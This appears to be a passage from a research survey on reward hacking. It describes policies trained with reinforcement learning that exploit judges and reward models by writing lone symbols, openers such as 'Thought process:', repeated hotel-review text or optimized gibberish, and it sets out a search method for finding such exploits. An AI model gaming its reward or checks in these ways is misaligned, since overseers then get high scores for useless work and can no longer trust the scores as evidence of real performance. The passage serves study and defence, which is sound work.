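They then drew 20,000 questions from the set, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini writes that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, checked that none of the ten test strings was among them, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. They call the resulting models Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs.

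The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average, and never more than 2.9% for any string on any benchmark. Its kappa with human graders was 0.90, so it wasn't simply rejecting every answer. Training on first sentences had taught it to reject a lone colon, even though a colon looks nothing like a first sentence.

Most of the drop in false positives came from ordinary training in judging answers rather than from the added examples. The base model had an average false positive rate of 12.6%. An earlier judge, built from the same base model and trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples, already had a rate of 1.1% and a kappa of 0.91. The 20,000 truncated solutions reduced the remaining false positives, mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the earlier judge still accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time.

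Zhao and colleagues evaluated the repaired judges on fixed strings and benchmarks, so a new policy might find an exploit that these tests didn't cover. Lyu and colleagues have some evidence of this. In two training runs, they used a hand-written rule to block the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run against the same judge. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, and the block delayed it by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The Master-RMs may well hold up better, because retraining on 20,000 examples is a broader repair than blocking one pattern.

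### The exploit came before the test

The other group, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), found its exploit in the same way. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they fine-tuned a small judge to check mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning made the judge a better reward by the usual standard, performance on a fixed test. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

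They trained a policy with each version of the judge, running the rule-based checker first. After about 450 iterations with the improved judge, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses did not rise similarly. The policy was writing either a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. This did not happen in training with the original judge, which was less accurate.

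Huang and colleagues built a test for this weakness only afterwards, using 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer to 471 problems. The original judge also failed in many cases, accepting answers made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect their policies were too weak to exploit the judge's weakness.

So in both projects the researchers wrote the test set after seeing from a policy's outputs what it should contain. They could have thought of some of it earlier. Software testers routinely try blank inputs, and by 2024 other researchers had shown that nonsensical strings could score well on benchmarks that use language-model judges. Zhao and colleagues came up with the colon themselves, after seeing the openers. But few auditors would have guessed that "Thought process:" would pass as a correct answer to an algebra problem, and before the collapse they had little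 reason to check.

A test written afterwards can also understate the danger, because training favours the strings that work best. When Huang and colleagues tested symbols as a group, Qwen2.5-7B accepted them only 8.3% of the time. Lyu and colleagues later tested a single "{" on the same problems, and the model accepted it on 69% of them.

### Newer judges

Models released in 2026 have improved unevenly. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B on 14 patterns, including the openers, with its reasoning mode switched off. It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%. Another new model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. That is a very good result, but all 14 patterns had been public for more than a year, and a policy trained against this judge would not be limited to them.

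Once the patterns are known, an audit can do more than list them. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded examples to expect in each training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Exposure is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of responses per step, p is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for it. In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy wrote "{" 2.5% of the time and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, for an exposure of 4.3. "Thought process:" had a higher false positive rate, 86%, but the policy wrote it only 0.7% of the time, for an exposure of 1.5. The policy exploited "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50.

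Exposure identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs where one occurred, while the false positive rate alone identified it in 6. An auditor who knows what to look for can therefore do better than one who only ranks the judge's mistakes.

However, the method needs that knowledge, and the researchers had to supply the patterns themselves. Only 19 of the 174,760 responses from the untouched policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, fitted any of the 14 patterns. The researchers made the patterns more common by adding the strings to the policy's fine-tuning data. Without that step, the policy exploited nothing in 300 training steps.

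Every exploit in the main runs also appeared on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight responses to the same question and scores each by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. An accepted response gets a boost of about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of responses, but only about 0.7 if it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, an accepted "{" may be the only success in its group, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. Tests on easy questions could miss this even if they included the strings that fool the judge.

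### A classifier that errs the other way

Language-model judges do not always rate near-empty or broken text favorably. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, to measure how often attacks made chatbots produce harmful answers. Some of their fine-tuned chatbots occasionally wrote degenerate text, such as one token repeated many times. The classifier labeled 73% of the degenerate responses unsafe, compared with 16% of the others.

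The 73% is very nearly an error rate, because the degenerate responses contained nothing harmful, whereas the 16% includes answers that really were harmful. In one case, 41% of a chatbot's responses under attack were degenerate, and the attack appeared to succeed 64% of the time. The success rate fell to 24.5% when Wolf and colleagues stopped counting degenerate responses as successes. Another chatbot appeared to give unsafe answers to 19% of harmful requests without any attack, but the corrected figure was 0.5%.

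Like the judges, this classifier can return only two verdicts, and neither means "there is nothing here to assess". Which one it returns for broken text seems to be an accident of its training. If the classifier were used to reward safe answers, its error would push a policy away from broken text, but if it were used to reward successful attacks, the same error would reward gibberish.

Wolf and colleagues caught these responses with simple rules. They counted a response as degenerate if it had fewer than three words, if fewer than 20% of its words were distinct, or if it was long and compressed to less than a fifth of its size. The first rule alone would catch nine of Zhao and colleagues' ten strings, missing only the sentence about solving the problem step by step. It would also reject a bare number such as "42", which is often a complete correct answer in mathematics.

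## How does a reward model trained on pairs score text unlike its training data?

A numerical reward model is trained on people's comparisons of responses. These comparisons constrain only the differences between scores, and only for responses like the ones compared. A page of repeated tokens is unlike those responses, so its score depends on how the model generalizes. Some models generalize sensibly, but others score nonsense higher than every good answer.

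### What comparisons leave open

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimizing the average of

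loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the other one. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

If a developer adds 100 to the score of every response to one prompt, the differences between those scores stay the same, and so does the loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the added constant can be different for every prompt. Lamparth and colleagues note that more data would not determine its value. These constants do no harm when a developer trains a policy, because responses to a prompt are compared only with each other. They matter when someone combines the scores of several reward models, since each model may have its own constants.

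A more serious gap appears when some responses to a prompt have no comparison linking them. Suppose people compare answer A with B, and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 100 to the scores of both C and D leaves the loss unchanged, although it may change which answer scores highest. An answer E that nobody compared with anything doesn't appear in the loss. If the reward model were a table with a separate entry for each response, E could have any score.

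Comparisons also don't show how bad a response is in absolute terms, because one of two terrible answers still wins. They don't show why it won, either. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, if most preferred answers are polite or detailed, the model may give these qualities more weight even for prompts where they are irrelevant. Replacing σ with a different curve would not help. Shapira and colleagues write the likelihood with a general increasing function, and it still depends only on the difference between two scores.

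### A feature that never varies

A reward model computes scores from features of the text rather than looking them up in a table, so training on a comparison between two responses also affects the scores of other responses with the same features. Whether this helps the model score unfamiliar text depends on which features varied in the comparisons.

Take a reward model with only two features:

score = w₁·a + w₂·b

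Here a is the quality of the content, from 0 to 3, and b is the number of repeated tokens. Suppose no response in the training data repeats tokens, so b is always zero. The score difference within each pair is then w₁(a⁺ − a⁻). The loss doesn't depend on w₂, so training leaves w₂ at its initial value.

Suppose w₁ ends up at 2 and w₂ happened to start at 0.03. The best possible content scores 6. A response with no content scores higher than that once it has more than 200 repeated tokens, and with 500 it scores 15. If w₂ had started at −0.03, the 500-token response would score −15 and training would push the policy away from it. The two reward models fit the comparisons equally well and would get identical results on any audit set without repeated tokens.

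Developers often add regularization, a penalty on large weights, which would shrink w₂ to zero because a nonzero w₂ doesn't improve the fit to the training data. This removes the bonus for repetition but adds no penalty for it, so an excellent answer followed by 500 repeated tokens scores 6, the same as the excellent answer alone.

### A trend continued too far

A feature can also cause trouble if it varied only over a narrow range in the training data, as length did in Gao and colleagues' example. Suppose training answers contained at most two apologies, and people somewhat preferred the apologetic ones. The model learns to add 0.8 points per apology. Within that range, the bonus is at most 1.6 points and may describe people's choices fairly well. If the model keeps adding 0.8 points per apology beyond that range, eight apologies earn more than the best possible content, and forty earn 32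 points.

More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the figure of 0.8. But an auditor who plotted score against number of apologies would at least see the trend and could guess which way training would push the policy. The reward model in Huang and colleagues' apology case may have learned a similar trend. For the repeated tokens, the auditor would have nothing to plot.

### From two features to a hidden state

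A real reward model has no hand-picked features like a and b. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. This list is its last hidden state, h. *HARVE* (2026) gives the usual formula for the score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The score is a weighted sum of the entries in the text's hidden state, with learned weights w. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends on how far the hidden state lies along that direction. Training adjusts the network so that preferred responses tend to lie farther along it than rejected ones. Gibberish also has a hidden state, so the model scores it in the same way.

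Responses that exploit a reward model do seem to have unusual internal representations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared exploiting responses with normal ones in the compressed internal representation of the paper's own reward model. The exploiting responses were consistently outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses hardly vary. But distance alone doesn't determine the score, because a hidden state can be far from all the usual ones in a direction perpendicular to w and still get an average score.

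*HARVE* uses this geometry to repair reward models. It collects pairs in which the reward model scored an exploit above a good response, and averages the shift in hidden state from the good response to the exploit. It then edits w so that the score is less sensitive to that shift. The method needs examples of the exploit, so it can't find a direction that nobody has seen exploited.

### How far a score can run

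The toy examples are exaggerated in that their scores can grow forever. Most transformers normalize the hidden state, rescaling it to a roughly fixed length, just before the final weighted sum. The score then can't exceed the length of w times the length of the hidden state, however many tokens the response repeats. For example, if those lengths are 1 and 64, no response can score above 64. But if ordinary answers score between −6 and 6, an exploit could still score ten times as high as the best ordinary answer.

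Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on squared error has a bounded expected output on every input if it has a normalization layer anywhere. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. In small experiments, networks without normalization continued the local trend beyond the edge of their training data, while the outputs of normalized networks soon levelled off.

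The bound grows with the number of training examples, so for a large dataset it may rule out very little. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the bound depends on how training chooses the weights, because a normalized network can fit its training data perfectly and still have no such bound. The theorem doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry loss, which reward models usually train on.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple networks without normalization. Outside the training range, their predictions became straight lines almost immediately, as in the apology example. Networks trained on a linear target extrapolated correctly if the training data covered every direction, but badly if one input had been constant throughout training, as b was in the repetition example.

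Some evidence also points to more cautious extrapolation. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to drift toward a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. The internal representations of unfamiliar inputs were smaller in magnitude, so the network's constant terms dominated the output.

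If reward models behaved this way, gibberish would get a default score, which could be high or low compared with the scores of ordinary answers. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't favor any particular constant, because a model that gives all responses the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever that score is. Even a middling default would beat the score of a poor but honest attempt. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network. Training a policy is similar because it is also a search for inputs with high scores.

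Developers may be able to influence how a reward model scores unfamiliar text by choosing how to label the unfamiliar examples in its training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) tested several kinds of fine-tuned model, including reward models. In a multiple-choice test, models that differed only in the unfamiliar examples in their training data made different predictions on unfamiliar questions. One model's predictions approached an even spread over all the options, while another's approached an even split between B and C.

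### Equal accuracy, different scores elsewhere

In the repetition example, reward models with w₂ at 0.03 and −0.03 did equally well on ordinary pairs. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can produce models that perform alike on ordinary test data but differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that language models relied on different shortcuts even when they differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that pairs of such models agreed on over 90% of ordinary test examples in nearly every task. Using different seeds for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, lowered agreement on those examples by only 1 or 2 points, but lowered it much more on test sets drawn from a different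 distribution.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the equivalent test on reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. For the middle size, accuracy on held-out summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different responses first more than half the time. Each model also scored its own top choices higher than the other models did, and using larger reward models did not eliminate this difference. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

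The best-of-16 test exposed the differences with only modest selection among ordinary language model samples. When two reward models disagree about which response is better, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models can share errors, and combining them can't remove those errors. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every reward model in a group gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

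Scores agreed more closely between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs. This suggests that a reward model's scores for unfamiliar text depend heavily on features learned in pretraining, as well as on the preference data.

### Sudoku grids, tiny summaries and repetition

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, 2022) tested the effect of missing data directly, using Sudoku because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The policy received the first part of a grid and wrote the rest, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. The classifier learned from labelled single grids rather than pairs, so its scores had no arbitrary constant, but its training data could still have gaps.

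In one experiment, a classifier was trained to tell valid grids from invalid ones using 400,000 grids that all ended in 1. It correctly classified 96.5% of held-out grids, which also ended in 1. It accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. A policy trained against this classifier reached an average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

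This clearly demonstrates extrapolation error. The classifier had no examples of grids ending in 4, so it had not learned from the data that such grids were good, yet it accepted most of the bad ones.

Two other Sudoku experiments show that misleading data can do similar damage. In one, the researchers mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid, out of a million, and made all 500 end in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data but accepted every one of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. The policy ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of all its grids were valid. A generator that only learned to imitate the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time, so most of the damage came from optimizing the reward.

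In the other, nearly all the invalid training grids had a repeated number among the last nine cells. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out data. Early in training, the policy mostly avoided such repeats, and its grids without them earned an average reward of about 0.98, although 93% of those grids were wrong.

Pang and colleagues also found failures in ordinary language tasks. In translation from Chinese, they rewarded each word according to whether a model judged it free of errors. Human annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and the trained policy put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. The policy overused "conduct" in another run and "in accordance with" in a third. All three runs used the same procedure, so an auditor who had studied one would have been watching for the wrong phrase in the next.

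One policy was trained to summarize sets of news articles, with a reward from a classifier that judged whether each summary was faithful to the articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens. The classifier was arguably right about faithfulness, since an almost empty summary contains nothing false, but it was a mistake to treat faithfulness as a complete measure of a good summary.

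The closest real counterpart to a w₂ of zero is BLEURT, a translation-scoring model trained on expert ratings. Of the 247,157 translations in its training data, only 58 had repeats making up more than 40% of their three-token sequences. When BLEURT scored the policy's translations of long passages during training, those above the 40% level averaged nearly the same score (42.7) as those with little repetition (42.3). The policy's translations became more repetitive as their scores rose.

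These experiments used small models, and the Sudoku classifier had only four layers. Pang and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. A modern reward model starts from a far larger language model trained on a lot of varied text, so it may better handle cases missing from its reward training data.

*reWordBench* (2025) measures how much accuracy reward models lose when someone alters the test inputs, for instance by paraphrasing them. A reward model trained to give similar scores to paraphrases lost less accuracy than an ordinary one, even under changes that had little to do with paraphrasing. The benefit did not extend to questions about safety, presumably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

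*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) addresses how a policy's responses shift during training. The researchers kept adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses, and the policy learned faster and did better on a separate test than one trained with the original reward model.

### When a pessimistic score works better

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that ordinary reward learning can fail in this way no matter how much data it has. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, as in the toy examples, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the comparisons come from a fixed dataset. The ordinary method finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, then picks the response that scores highest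 under those weights.

With enough data, the estimated weights approach the true ones along the directions in which compared responses differ. The proof measures error using the matrix

Σ = average of (φ(y₁) − φ(y₀)) (φ(y₁) − φ(y₀))ᵀ

where φ(y) is the list of a response's features. In the repetition example, the entry of Σ for b is zero, so an error in w₂ doesn't count toward the measured error, however large it is.

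Their counterexample has four possible responses. The true weights of the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | With 2, n − 1 times |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | With 1, n − 1 times; with 3, once |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | With 2, once |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | None |

Responses 1 and 2 both have the first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. The only information about it comes from the single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3, but people's choices are noisy, so it wins with a probability of about 27%. If it wins, the ordinary method gives the first feature a positive weight and will usually choose response 1 or 2, which are at least one point worse than response 4. Increasing n only adds comparisons between responses 1 and 2, so the expected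 loss from choosing the wrong response stays above 0.1 however large n is.

A pessimistic method subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score, in effect using the lowest score reasonably compatible with the data. Responses 1 and 2 get a large margin because their scores depend on the poorly measured first feature. Response 4 gets a smaller one because its score depends only on the second feature, which n − 1 comparisons have measured. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

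Nobody compared response 4 with anything, but the data still cover it because responses 1 and 2 differ by exactly the feature that response 4 has. Zhu and colleagues need this coverage only for the responses that the best policy would give. Bad responses can be poorly covered because their margins keep the policy away from them.

Pessimism would also penalize the repeated tokens. If the developer knows only that w₂ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, then 500 repeated tokens might lower the score by 25 points, and the pessimistic score assumes that they do. But an excellent answer in an unfamiliar style loses points for the same reason.

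This result is harder to apply to a real reward model, whose features change during training. When the reward isn't linear in its parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it. They also say that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks, and suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can serve a similar purpose. Eisenstein and colleagues are more sceptical of that penalty, because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy, whereas the responses in the training pairs often come from other models.

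### Why unfamiliar text often gets a sensible score

A reward model may have been trained on repeated tokens even if its preference data contains none. Most reward models start as pretrained language models, which are trained on plenty of spam, broken web pages and garbled text. Their hidden states may represent gibberish as an extreme case of ordinary incoherence.

That would change the repetition example. Replace b with a feature c for incoherence, which ranges from 0 to 2 in the training data. People dislike muddled answers, so training gives c a weight of −1.5. If a page of repeated tokens has a c of 8, it loses 12 points. Extending the trend beyond the data gives the right result here, though it gave a badly wrong one for apologies. The preference data cover the repeated tokens in Zhu and colleagues' sense, even though no training pair included such a response.

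Some evidence suggests that rewards can generalize this well. The judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained on truncated solutions also learned to reject a lone colon. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct, then checked all 25,600 responses from each run against an answer key. With the paper's method, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and longer responses earned no extra reward.

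This is a good result because the check covered the policy's own responses as they changed. It shows that a reward can stay accurate as a policy changes, but the run lasted only 100 steps, so this may not hold under prolonged optimization. The questions also had known answers, and a judge gave the reward instead of a model trained on pairs.

A reward model that scores unfamiliar text well on average can still be exploited, because training against it favours the responses with the highest scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. If their scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of a million independent draws would be about 5 points above the average, and the best of 10⁹⁴⁰ would be about 66 points above. Gibberish could therefore score far below good answers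 on average and still include the highest-scoring response.

The figure of 66 shouldn't be taken literally, because real scores are not independent draws (similar texts tend to get similar scores) and normalization limits how high they can go. But a similar effect occurs in image classifiers. When researchers adjust an image to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog, they often get a tangle of dog-like textures instead of a dog. The same classifier may recognize photographs of dogs well, including breeds it never saw in training.

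## Does unfamiliar text score high in general, or only text found by optimization?

On two leading reward models, random gibberish scores far below good answers, but gibberish found by optimization scores far above them. An auditor who tested either model with random strings would have correctly concluded that gibberish scores low on average, but would have missed the exploits.

### A search through gibberish

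*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes the search. A language model answers a user's question in ordinary prose. A fixed rule turns the answer into nonsense by replacing its tokens with unrelated ones, and a reward model scores the nonsense as a reply to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward, so the language model gradually learns to write whatever scores highest after the replacement. The researchers needed only the reward model's scores. Earlier attacks of this kind, such as Adv-RM, searched only readable text.

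The researchers tried two replacement rules, A and B, against two reward models developed by Skywork, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. For each of 100 prompts, they scored eight pieces of optimized gibberish and, for comparison, one GPT-5 answer and eight strings of 2,048 randomly drawn tokens.

| Response | Llama-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
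|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimized gibberish, rule A | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, rule B | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

When a prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama-based model gave GPT-5's story 30.63 and gave 43.75 to a response made of repeated code fragments and scraps of several languages. On average, rule B's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26 points on this model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that people would choose the GPT-5 answer about once in 260 billion comparisons.

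This reward model came first on RewardBench 2, with 84.1%. The wrong responses closest to nonsense in that benchmark are in a group of 495 prompts, where they are off-topic or fail to answer the question. Malik and colleagues found that the model picked the right response on 98.4% of these prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the model scored between 77.3 and 96.4 on six other fixed benchmarks.

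On the Qwen-based model, eight of the 800 random strings beat GPT-5. Random strings get similar scores, so all eight may come from one prompt on which GPT-5's answer scored very badly. Of the 57 rule B responses that did not beat GPT-5 on this model, 48 came from six prompts.

### How the score climbed

The replacement rule alone does not produce high scores. Before training, text scrambled by rule B averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based reward model, well below the average for random tokens, and only nine of 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's. During training, the rule stayed the same, but the language model learned which answers the rule would turn into high-scoring nonsense. The average rose past GPT-5's and ended at 43.78.

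Rule A's responses got most of their average score from the last 256 tokens. The researchers cut the responses short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. The shortest versions averaged below zero, and longer ones had modest positive scores. The average was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but above 30 at the full 2,048.

The researchers suggest that the reward model gives the extreme score only when the pattern runs for long enough. This test can't rule out that the last 256 tokens would score highly by themselves. Either way, training had scored only whole responses, so nothing pushed the shorter pieces to score well. An auditor who cut every response to 1,500 tokens to save computing time would have seen averages well below GPT-5's. She also would have seen no trend to extend to longer responses, as she could have with the short answers in the earlier example about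 apologies.

### Would ordinary training get there?

The experiment shows that very high-scoring gibberish exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds it. The researchers switched off the KL penalty, so nothing penalized moving away from the reference policy, and the replacement rule made the search start from gibberish. In ordinary training, the reward model scores text that the policy itself writes, and a policy that starts from fluent prose will almost never write anything like these strings. If it did drift towards gibberish, it would probably get low scores first, because unoptimized gibberish scores badly.

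Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how much KL divergence from the base model would be needed to produce such text. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with an older reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores had a single peak and a slight skew toward high values. They then searched for higher scores by swapping tokens in 133-token strings. The best string scored only 2.24, and its probability under their base model, Llama 2 7B-chat, was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰.

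Suppose a policy writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is 13.35 nats, and its average reward is less than 0.03 points higher. A policy with the same KL divergence could instead write only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of the base model's responses. A KL penalty would therefore steer training away from the strange string and towards high-scoring responses that the base model is more likely to write.

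This is good evidence about the strings the search found, but weak evidence about those it didn't find. Kwa and colleagues say they covered only part of the possible strings and that a stronger search might find more. The later gibberish search, which used different reward models and strings 15 times as long, found far larger exploits. Those exploits may also be less improbable per token than their strangeness suggests, because a language model that has just seen a fragment repeated several times tends to predict another repeat.

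### Every possible one-token answer

Researchers can test every possible response if the responses are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They include word fragments, bits of code, emoji and blank space, most of which no auditor would collect as answers.

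In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. In one Llama-based model, the average token scored −6.8 and the best, "freedom", scored 3.4, more than six standard deviations higher. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly code fragments. In a Gemma-based model from the same developer, the highest-scoring tokens were words such as "love" and "wonder". So even an exhaustive search for the maximum found sensible answers in these two models.

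The scan did find other errors. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever. Words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", scored near the bottom in some models, although the question was about the greatest thing. Since training steers a policy away from low-scoring text, an error like this would cause omissions, which are harder to notice than strange outputs.

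To find longer answers, Christian and colleagues swapped tokens, as Kwa and colleagues had. On the Gemma-based model, a three-token answer scored 9.4, about twice as high as the best single tokens. It contained stray formatting marks but still named something good, life. Two answers of around 20 tokens were ungrammatical but addressed the question. One named love, and the other said that the best thing is subjective. A search for the lowest score produced code fragments that scored about −17. These results are mildly reassuring, but they come from one small model and from responses a hundredth as long as the optimized gibberish.

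A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), shows how the choice of measure can hide extreme scores. It used 54 prompts to compare reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words like "success", and the Gemma-based models to words like "friends". The paper traced this difference to the underlying language models by treating the gap between two models' log-probabilities for a token as a reward.

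Unweighted, that reward could be very large for junk tokens that neither model would write, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The researchers therefore weighted each token by its average probability under the two models, which ranked "Freedom" highest for Llama. This weighting is a sensible way to describe how the models differ in ordinary use, but it gives little weight to the junk tokens, which a policy trained on the unweighted reward without a KL penalty might well learn to write.

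### A hotel review for every sentence

Training can also find an exploit of this kind without a rule that scrambles the output. The clearest example comes from machine translation, where developers use automatic metrics to score translations. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do essentially the same job, since both score the quality of generated text. Pang and colleagues found that BLEURT, a metric that scores a translation by comparing it with a human one, did not penalize repetition.

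Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, further trained competent translation models to score highly on one metric at a time. For each sentence, the model proposed several translations, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its score on BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the human translation, fell to zero.

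The model had begun to give unrelated sentences the same translation. A clumsy German passage praising a hotel's location and staff accounted for 689 of its 3,003 test translations, and a nearly identical passage for another 386. On BLEURT, where scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, the hotel passage scored 0.83 when the human translation was "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 when the human translation was just the letter "a".

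Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's original training data, which made the passage fairly easy for the model to reach. They suspect that BLEURT scores the passage so highly because its own training data came partly from the same kind of material. With a different metric, BARTScore, a German-to-English model ended up repeating "Mallorca!" over and over.

BLEURT caused no such collapse when the models translated into English, and two other metrics, COMET and UniTE, caused none in any language pair. Yan and colleagues could also prevent the collapse by adding the ordinary objective of imitating human translations, which, like a KL penalty, discourages the model from departing from its earlier behaviour. Training on BLEURT together with a second metric worked too, presumably because the hotel passage did not score high on both.

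### Average error and error at the maximum

When an auditor scores a random sample, she can estimate the reward model's average error on the distribution she sampled from. Write e(y) for the proxy reward of response y minus its gold reward, μ for her audit distribution and π for the trained policy. Then

average of e(y) under π ≤ C × average of |e(y)| under μ

where C is the largest value of π(y) / μ(y) over all responses. If the policy writes much the same things as the auditor sampled, C is close to 1, and a small error in the audit guarantees a small error in use. If the policy mostly writes one string that the audit distribution almost never produces, C is enormous and the guarantee is worthless. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that published guarantees against overoptimization depend on coverage in a similar way, in their case on what the base policy covers.

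Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 strings correctly and one string 40 points too high. The average error is 0.004 points, which any auditor would accept. But if that string has the highest score, a policy trained for long enough without a penalty will write it every time, and the average error on its outputs will be 40 points.

The random strings in the gibberish experiment showed no sign of such an error. On the Llama-based model, the lowest-scoring of the eight strings for each prompt averaged −4.16 and the highest-scoring averaged −2.33, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. By that estimate, rule B's gibberish scored more than 70 standard deviations above the random average.

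A gap that large does not require a very unusual distribution of scores. For strings of 2,048 tokens, the earlier bell-curve calculation would put the highest score about 220 standard deviations above the average. This estimate is rough, but it means that finding no unusual scores in a sample of random gibberish is no evidence against an exploit of this size.

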